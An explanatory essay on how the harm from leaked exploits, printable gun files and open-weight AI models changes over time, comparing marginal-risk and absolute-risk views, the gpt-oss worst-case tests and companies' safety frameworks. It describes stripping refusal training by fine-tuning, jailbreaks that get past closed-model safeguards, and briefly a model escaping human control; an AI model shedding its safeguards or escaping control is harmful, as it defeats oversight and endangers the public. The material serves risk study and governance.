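# How fast leaked exploits, gun files and open AI models lose their power to harm

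## What it means for a released artifact to lose harmful value

A released artifact is a published file or piece of information that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. Its harmful value is the harm it lets people do at a particular time, given the defences in place. This value can fall quickly, slowly or not at all, and it can also rise, although the artifact itself never changes.

Leaked software exploits, printable gun designs and AI model weights are all released artifacts that can be used to cause harm. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency hacking tool that let anyone who downloaded it break into computers running a flawed version of Windows. Design files for plastic pistols let anyone with a 3D printer make a working firearm at home. Model weights let anyone with suitable hardware run the model without asking its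 developer. An exploit stops working on each computer once its owner installs the fix, but a gun file keeps working as long as people can print it and buy ammunition. Model weights are harder to classify because some of the attacks a model could assist target software, which defenders can repair, and others do not.

Taking a file down from a website does little once people hold copies. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Mistral AI, a French developer that published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI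 and the Chinese developer Z.AI, counts this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem.

### Exploits, patches and models

An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. It protects only the systems that have installed it, so the flaw can remain useful to attackers long after the software's maker releases the patch.

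The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces in response to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model can be used only through its developer's service. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer of a closed model can monitor use, screen requests with automatic filters, ban accounts, fix weaknesses, and withdraw the model. These measures all depend on the developer's control of the service. The developer cannot see or block what a user does with downloaded weights on a private machine.

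Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that stays with the weights after release. But it is stored in the same numbers that users can now alter, so fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can remove it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and protection against tampering can at best make this onerous. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and republish the altered model, so ordinary users can download it without doing the work themselves.

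The contrast between open and closed models has limits. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, which for now keeps many people from using them. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, for instance with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A developer who discovers a jailbreak of a closed model can respond to it, but cannot change the copies of an open model that other people already have.

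### An expression for harmful value

A simple expression helps to separate the things that can change after a release:

H(t) = N(t) × p(t) × D(t)

The harmful value of a released artifact at time t, measured as harm per month, is H(t) = N(t) × p(t) × D(t). N(t) is the number of people who would use the artifact to do harm in that month, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D(t) is the harm per success. The formula assumes that each person makes one attempt per month.

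Risk modellers already use more detailed versions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate expected annual loss from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that all the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage that follows. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) contains a similar model for attempts to make a dangerous pathogen, in which the chance of success depends on how much time the attacker spends.

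The short form multiplies averages, which can understate the total because a skilled team is more likely than a novice to succeed and probably picks a more valuable target. Where one success could be catastrophic, an expected value is also a poor guide to how bad the worst month could be. But three factors are enough to track whether harmful value is rising or falling.

### Four routes by which harmful value changes

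**Someone fixes the target.** This is how exploits usually lose their harmful value, because a fix lowers p, the chance of success. Software is well suited to this route because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). Publication can speed up the repair by showing the software's maker what to fix. Other targets are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. How fast p falls depends on how fast the fix spreads, so a fix that costs too much to install leaves p nearly unchanged.

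**Something better becomes available.** Displacement happens when an artifact loses importance because something as good or better is freely available. It lowers N, the number of users. Hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of building a model with a given level of performance falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More developers can then build and publish a model that matches an older one, and users move to the newer file. Displacement doesn't change p or D, because anyone who goes back to the old weights can do as much with them as before. Attackers also switch to other tools, possibly doing more damage with them, so the harmful value of one file can fall to almost nothing while total harm grows.

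**Defences improve elsewhere.** The weakness remains, but society gets better at dealing with attacks on it, which can lower any of the three factors. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, which roughly correspond to N, p and D. Avoidance discourages or prevents the dangerous use, as criminal penalties might. Defence blocks an attack under way or reduces its first effects, and remedy limits the damage that follows. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, gives examples that fit. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack less likely to succeed, while stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for recovery reduce the harm if one does. A model's danger therefore depends partly on the society that receives it. Tse and colleagues apply this conclusion to release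 decisions, since the same capability can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk depending on how resilient a society is at the time.

**Complementary tools get cheaper or easier to use.** An artifact is rarely enough on its own, and N and p rise when the other things it needs become cheaper or easier to use. A gun file is more useful to a criminal after the price of printers drops. An exploit that once required an expert becomes usable by amateurs after somebody packages it as a ready-made program. Toner raises the possibility that new techniques could suddenly make AI models already in circulation much more capable hackers, which would raise their harmful value without any change to the weights. People may therefore be able to do more with a model later than tests on release day showed.

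These routes can affect the same artifact at once, in opposite directions. A year after its release, an open-weight model may face better-patched software and have fewer users, but the remaining users may have learned to get more out of it. Whether an artifact's harmful value rises or falls overall is an empirical question.

### Half-life

The half-life of an artifact is the time its harmful value takes to fall by half. For exploits, "half-life" also means the time owners take to fix half of the vulnerable systems.

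Suppose that 200 people a month try a leaked exploit against companies at random, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. Harmful value is then 200 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $1 million a month. If patching halves the number of vulnerable systems every month, the chance of success drops to one in twenty after one month and one in forty after two. Harmful value drops to $500,000 a month and then to $250,000, so its half-life is one month.

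With a constant half-life h, harmful value follows H(t) = H(0) × (1/2)^(t/h), and total harm over the artifact's life is H(0) × h ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × H(0) × h. Doubling either the initial harmful value or the half-life therefore doubles the total. In the example, where H(0) is $1 million a month and h is one month, the total is about $1.44 million. With a half-life of five years, it would be about $87 million.

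The two meanings of half-life coincide in this example only because the other factors stay constant. If someone turns the exploit into an easy-to-use tool and the number of users doubles to 400 in the first month, harmful value stays at $1 million a month even though half of the systems are safe. Attackers who scan the internet for unpatched machines instead of choosing targets at random also keep most of their chance of success until such machines become scarce. A constant half-life is also a simplification, because the most careful owners patch first and the second halving may therefore take longer than the first.

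### Remaining harm and avoidable harm

An artifact's remaining harm is the harm it can still do, which depends on H(t) from now on. Its avoidable harm is only the harm that the release added, which is the difference in harm between a history with the release and one without it.

If an open-weight model enables $2 million of harm a month, and another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later anyway, the avoidable harm of the earlier release is $12 million. This assumes that attackers could switch between the models without loss and that defences would have developed in the same way. After those six months, people can still do $2 million of harm a month with that kind of capability until something changes. The model is therefore still dangerous, even though its developer could have prevented only the first $12 million of harm by withholding it.

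Avoidable harm depends largely on what would have happened without the release. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it, by getting it from other attackers, or because another group would have published it. They would leave the last possibility out of the decision, since every publisher could justify publishing by saying that another group would. They think a researcher should instead ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. The size of the avoidable harm therefore depends on whether one developer holds back or all of them do. In the example above, a rule that bound every developer would avoid far more than $12 million.

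Marginal risk, the forward-looking version of avoidable harm, is the risk a release adds compared with a stated baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses existing models and other technologies as its baseline. A pre-AI baseline would exclude modern AI models and compare a release with tools such as textbooks and search engines. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so the same release will usually look less risky. NTIA also relies on marginal risk, but cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

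### Three views of an open model's danger

People who disagree about open-weight models often disagree about which of these quantities should matter most. One view is that a release is dangerous in proportion to its lead, the time until another equally capable model is freely available, because the release is responsible only for the harm done in that interval. Another view is that absolute capability matters, meaning what the model can do regardless of what else is available, because many releases that each add little can together add a great deal. Toner argues for watching the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its general availability, because defences can still be built in that period, before most attackers have the capability.

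Lead is easy to confuse with lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI put that lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in mid-2026. A model can be half a year behind the best closed models and still have a long lead over every other freely downloadable model.

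## The case for judging a model by its lead over what is already available

If attackers can already download an equally useful model, a developer that refuses to release another one prevents no harm and gives up the good the release would have done. In the earlier example, a six-month lead added $12 million of harm, and a release with no lead would have added none.

The benefits of openness strengthen the argument, because developers who withhold a model just in case also withhold those benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe several in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Companies can adapt an open model to private data, such as medical records, without sending the data to an outside developer. Researchers can study the weights directly, work without safety filters that would spoil an experiment, and repeat the work years later, whereas developers regularly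 retire closed models. Outsiders can find faults that the developer missed, and more people can help decide how a model should behave. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, so they depend less on a few providers.

Some of these benefits depend on more than the weights. For example, researchers need the training data to trace a model's biases to their source, and most developers of open models do not share it. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models will do much to reduce the concentration of power among suppliers of chips and computing. The benefits lost by withholding a model therefore vary, but there are nearly always some.

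### Six steps for finding the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned the argument into a six-step procedure based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws that an attacker could exploit.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the way attackers would go about it, and the attackers themselves. Here they range from lone hackers to states, and they would use a model to search programs for flaws.

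2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails, and free software such as Metasploit, which helps to automate the search. They also have a built-in advantage, since they need only one working flaw and defenders have to deal with all of them.

3. Describe the defences that already exist. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first and patch what they find. They also layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report flaws.

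4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but nobody could tell whether these relied on open models.

5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had used them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so faster analysis should help them more.

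6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk of this kind, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and victims had already come forward. The procedure therefore does not always support release.

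The conclusion about vulnerability detection is also more than two years old, and the assumptions in step 6 look less safe than they did. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Mythos is a closed model, so the warning isn't direct evidence about the marginal risk of open ones. But anyone planning to publish a model with similar skills would have to repeat the six steps rather than rely on the answer from 2024.

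### What earlier studies of misuse left out

Kapoor and colleagues then used their six steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse: targeted phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Most did not clearly establish how much open models added to existing risk.

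Research on biological weapons shows why the missing steps matter. A study can correctly find that an open language model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Readers will conclude from this that the model is dangerous unless they also ask what was available before. The same information is on the internet, so those who ask may conclude that the model adds nothing. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement over open models arose because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

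An incomplete study fails to show that open models add risk, but they may still add some. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their procedure cannot settle whether to release a model. It cannot weigh added risk against added benefit, and it covers only the kinds of misuse people have already thought of.

### US policy from 2024 to 2026

NTIA also based its 2024 report on marginal risk, partly to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with similar risks and benefits. The agency counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with an open model than with a closed one. It must exceed the risk from smaller models and from other technologies, such as search engines. And it must come from future releases and add to the risk from existing open models, because restrictions can do little about models people already have.

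These conditions are demanding, and because researchers mostly study models that are already public, proof that a release is dangerous may appear only after the release. NTIA acknowledged this problem, concluding that the evidence in 2024 was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and that a ban would have cut off much of the evidence the government needed.

NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor risks through research, audits and tests, including tests of closed models, whose abilities give early warning of what open models will be able to do. Officials would compare the results with thresholds chosen beforehand and, if a model crossed one, could restrict access or take other measures. They would also track the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before anyone can download a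 model with the dangerous capability. NTIA warned that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

By December 2026 the White House openly supported open-weight models. In June President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that open models would be exempt. The Straits Times cited unnamed sources who said the exemption covered even Chinese models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of US press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said exempt models might still face review later if their capabilities jumped. That would be close to NTIA's idea of monitoring first and acting later, but the White House may never publish the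 framework, so the details come from what unnamed people told reporters.

In November a White House official described "strong support" for open-weight models as the administration's long-standing policy, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. But officials were weighing tougher action against Chinese models. They preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which relays a New York Times report. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made that appeal on 2 December.

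Supporters of the lead view would want the result of this policy, but the administration has different reasons for it. It backs open models because they give startups a cheaper and more dependable alternative to closed ones, and because it wants American models to compete with Chinese ones. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the added risk is small.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the lead view when it published the weights of its model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis than in OpenAI's previous releases on "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. Their reason was that a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after an open release, so it needs to know beforehand what publication will change.

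Irreversibility can also support the opposite conclusion, because a developer that cannot correct a mistake has reason to worry more about what the model can do in absolute terms, especially if its estimate of the baseline might be wrong. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level of risk.

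Users can remove an open model's refusals, so tests of the published version of gpt-oss would have shown little about the worst case. The researchers also tested an adversarially fine-tuned version. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could modify gpt-oss but not train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers compared the model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate the most an attacker could get from the public version with jailbreaks.

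OpenAI ran four biology tests. Tacit Knowledge covers practical know-how that is hard to find in writing, and ProtocolQA covers mistakes in laboratory instructions. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about biological threats, and TroubleshootingBench requires working out what went wrong in procedures that experts had used but never put online. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more.

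| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly higher than the others |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

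The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, by a small margin. Even that margin probably overstates its lead, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way. When they tested gpt-oss without fine-tuning or web browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests. Part of the comparison was also out of date before OpenAI had completed the study, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis and so were not tested.

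The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, and no version of gpt-oss beat it. Most of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, where players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code on a private machine, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed on a live network.

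Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the tests were noisy and mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The scores also don't measure other things attackers care about, such as how easy a model is to run and how often it makes things up.

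### A laboratory trial with novices

High scores on biology tests do not show that a model helps anyone make a pathogen. Supporters of openness often point out that the relevant information is already public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that sufficiently capable models could help people turn public information into biological weapons, according to The Straits Times. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models give people any help beyond what the internet provides.

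Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction.

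Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), the pre-AI baseline. The trial therefore found no sign that models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

But the trial had so few successes that it could have missed a large effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to more than doubling them.

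Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

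The trial is evidence about open models even though the participants used closed ones. The developers had switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so participants had roughly the access they would have had to an open model of the same ability. If that access adds little to what people can do with the internet, publishing such a model also adds little, whatever other AI models exist. But the trial supports this only for novices working alone for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. Those models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a newer model that made fewer such mistakes might help more. Trained biologists might also get more out of the same models.

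### Whether attackers can use the closed model

If a closed model's safeguards stop attackers from using it, including that model in the baseline makes an open release look safer than it is. A developer might argue on that basis that its open release adds nothing because the closed model can already do the same things.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that analysts should check how well a closed model's safeguards work before assuming the model is safer than an open one. Users have often bypassed such safeguards. In cybersecurity, the provider also has to distinguish attackers from defenders, who make many of the same requests when they look for flaws in their own software. In 2024, NTIA considered it still unclear how much harder closed models are to misuse than open ones.

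How much a new open model helps an attacker can depend heavily on how often the safeguards on closed models hold. Suppose an attacker would succeed in 20% of attempts with the best closed model, 18% with the new open model and 8% with the best existing open one. If the attacker can always get around the closed model's safeguards, the release adds nothing, because the closed model is still the better tool. If the safeguards always hold, the release adds 10 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, raising it from 8% to 18%. If they hold half of the time, it adds 5 points on average.

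The biology comparison between gpt-oss and o3 assumed that o3's safeguards would always fail. If those safeguards held, only the comparison with other open models would matter, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss had a small lead over those models. The cybersecurity tests included no other open model, so they could not measure how much the release would help an attacker whom o3's safeguards had stopped.

The comparison is even less useful when a developer restricts access to a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Most attackers cannot get an account, let alone try a jailbreak. If another developer published the weights of an equally skilled model, these attackers would gain a new capability, even though the closed model had existed for months.

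## The case for judging a model by what it can do in absolute terms

People who judge models by absolute capability start from the fact that an attack does the same harm whether the attackers used the first model that could help them or the tenth. They would set a limit on how much danger society should accept and oppose any open release that exceeds it, even if others have already passed it. In the earlier example, only the first $12 million of harm counts under the lead view, although the victims go on losing $2 million a month.

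Older industries work in roughly this way. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management involves assessing how severe and likely a harm is, and using explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI companies. One of its criteria is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. The companies scored low overall.

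AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many people would try and how good the defences are. But developers can test capability before a release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are so rare and so dependent on circumstances. It considers marginal risk generally easier to measure, which is an advantage of the lead view.

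### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Even Anthropic's threshold contains a comparison, because a model "helps" only if people do better with it than without it. The important question is whether the baseline stays fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a pre-AI baseline, which can stay at the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline, which rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

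Suppose an attacker would succeed in 5% of attempts without modern AI, 8% with the best model already available and 9% with a new model. The new model adds 4 percentage points to the pre-AI baseline and 1 point to the post-AI baseline. The 4 points are the total increase in the attacker's success rate due to AI, and 1 of those points would come from this release.

A company that reports only "low marginal risk" could be using either baseline. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify their baseline. Williams and colleagues list other possible baselines, including human performance and the company's own previous model.

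### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen worry most that, under post-AI baselines, every model could look safe while the total risk from all of them became unacceptable. For example, suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, and every developer uses the full allowance. If the danger level starts at 100, it reaches 100 × 1.05ⁿ after n releases.

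| Number of releases | Level of danger | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

All fifteen releases stay within the rule, but after the last one the world is more than twice as dangerous as it was at the start. A 5% limit measured from the starting level would block the second release.

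Each release also adds more harm than the one before. If the danger starts at $2 million of harm a month, the first release adds $100,000 a month and the tenth adds about $155,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Such a rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. A developer that could not publish one model 63% more dangerous than the last could reach the same level in ten smaller steps. If ten developers each raised the level of danger by 1% a month, building on one another's releases, it would more than triple within a year.

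The arithmetic shows how a rule could fail, but it isn't evidence that risk has grown in this way. It also assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders reduced the harm from any given model by 5% between releases, total harm would stay almost flat, because 1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1. Still, OpenAI's researchers gave the possibility of such growth in risk as a reason to consider absolute risk when they tested gpt-oss. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls it "risk creep".

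### What companies promise about their competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, a document setting out how they would handle the most severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a company might weaken its safeguards after a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

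**Anthropic** has moved furthest from an absolute standard. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the authorities. In October 2024 it added a broader exception that let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

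Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic says it can no longer promise to reach an acceptable level of absolute risk regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if a careful developer paused and the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The new policy keeps parts of the absolute view. Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If an argument about marginal risk is a major reason for a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

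Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case for the models' safety or match its competitors' precautions. Neither promise applies if a close competitor is careless, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. The lead view and the absolute view differ most in this situation.

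OpenAI introduced its exception in April 2025. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, having previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

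This wording may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. In November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. A developer following the absolute view would do this, but the lead view would also recommend holding back any dangerous model that had no equal elsewhere.

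In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted this line in September 2025, but the new version still allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Google DeepMind can also relax security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

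Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this definition could let two equally dangerous models each fall outside the "critical" level because the other exists. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

Microsoft and Amazon were less specific. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools.

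### Why the comparison is hard to make

A company that wants to weaken its safeguards because of a competitor has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk would stay the same if it weakened its own. Williams and colleagues think all three judgements are difficult, and that companies' frameworks do not explain how to make them.

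Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company judging a competitor's model often has to rely on the competitor's published results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates that model, it gains an unjustified excuse to lower its own protections.

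Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues think companies lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, and so are unlikely to judge anyone else's reliably.

Both judgements are much easier when the competitor's model is open. Anyone can download the weights and test the model, and there is no need to guess how well its safeguards work, because users can remove them by fine-tuning. Showing that total risk would not rise is still difficult.

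Williams and colleagues argue that a model adds no risk of deliberate misuse beyond a competitor's more dangerous model only if at least three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. But an attacker may know only the most famous product, or may lack the hardware to run an open model. Different models may also be good at different parts of an attack. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

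Other risks grow with every additional deployment. If a company relaxes its protections against bad health advice, more people will receive it, whatever its competitors do. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

Supporters of the lead view could accept all of this. The conditions show that a careful analysis will often find more added risk than a careless one, which is a reason to measure marginal risk better, not to stop using it. But Williams and colleagues also argue that safety standards could fall even if every company measured correctly. Many small increases in risk could go unnoticed, as in the example of the fifteen releases. Standards could also fall suddenly if one company abandoned its safeguards and the others followed to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise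 to stay more protective than its competitor would limit such a fall, but its safeguards could be slightly better than the worst company's and still be far below the level it once considered necessary.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

There is a moral objection too. Imagine a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would think this acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. The fact that others do the same thing is sometimes a fair excuse, but rarely for putting other people's lives at risk.

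When regulators in other industries make comparisons, they usually do so to keep standards high. European transport rules include the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biosecurity offers a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning. People may see less added risk in another laboratory working with a virus that several already hold than in work on a new pathogen, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

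The example of the two laboratories doesn't quite work as an objection to the lead view, however. Each laboratory has its own chance of starting a pandemic, so the second adds nearly a full percentage point of risk a month, and someone who holds the lead view would condemn it too. A case where the harm would happen anyway is harder for the lead view to handle.

Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine, yet together the mines caused the illness. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable. If several developers publish equally dangerous models, each can make the same excuse, and under a rule that considers each developer separately, none will be held responsible.

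The excuse also makes cooperation harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The prediction that somebody else will publish then makes publication more likely. To prevent this, Shevlane and Dafoe advise asking which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it.

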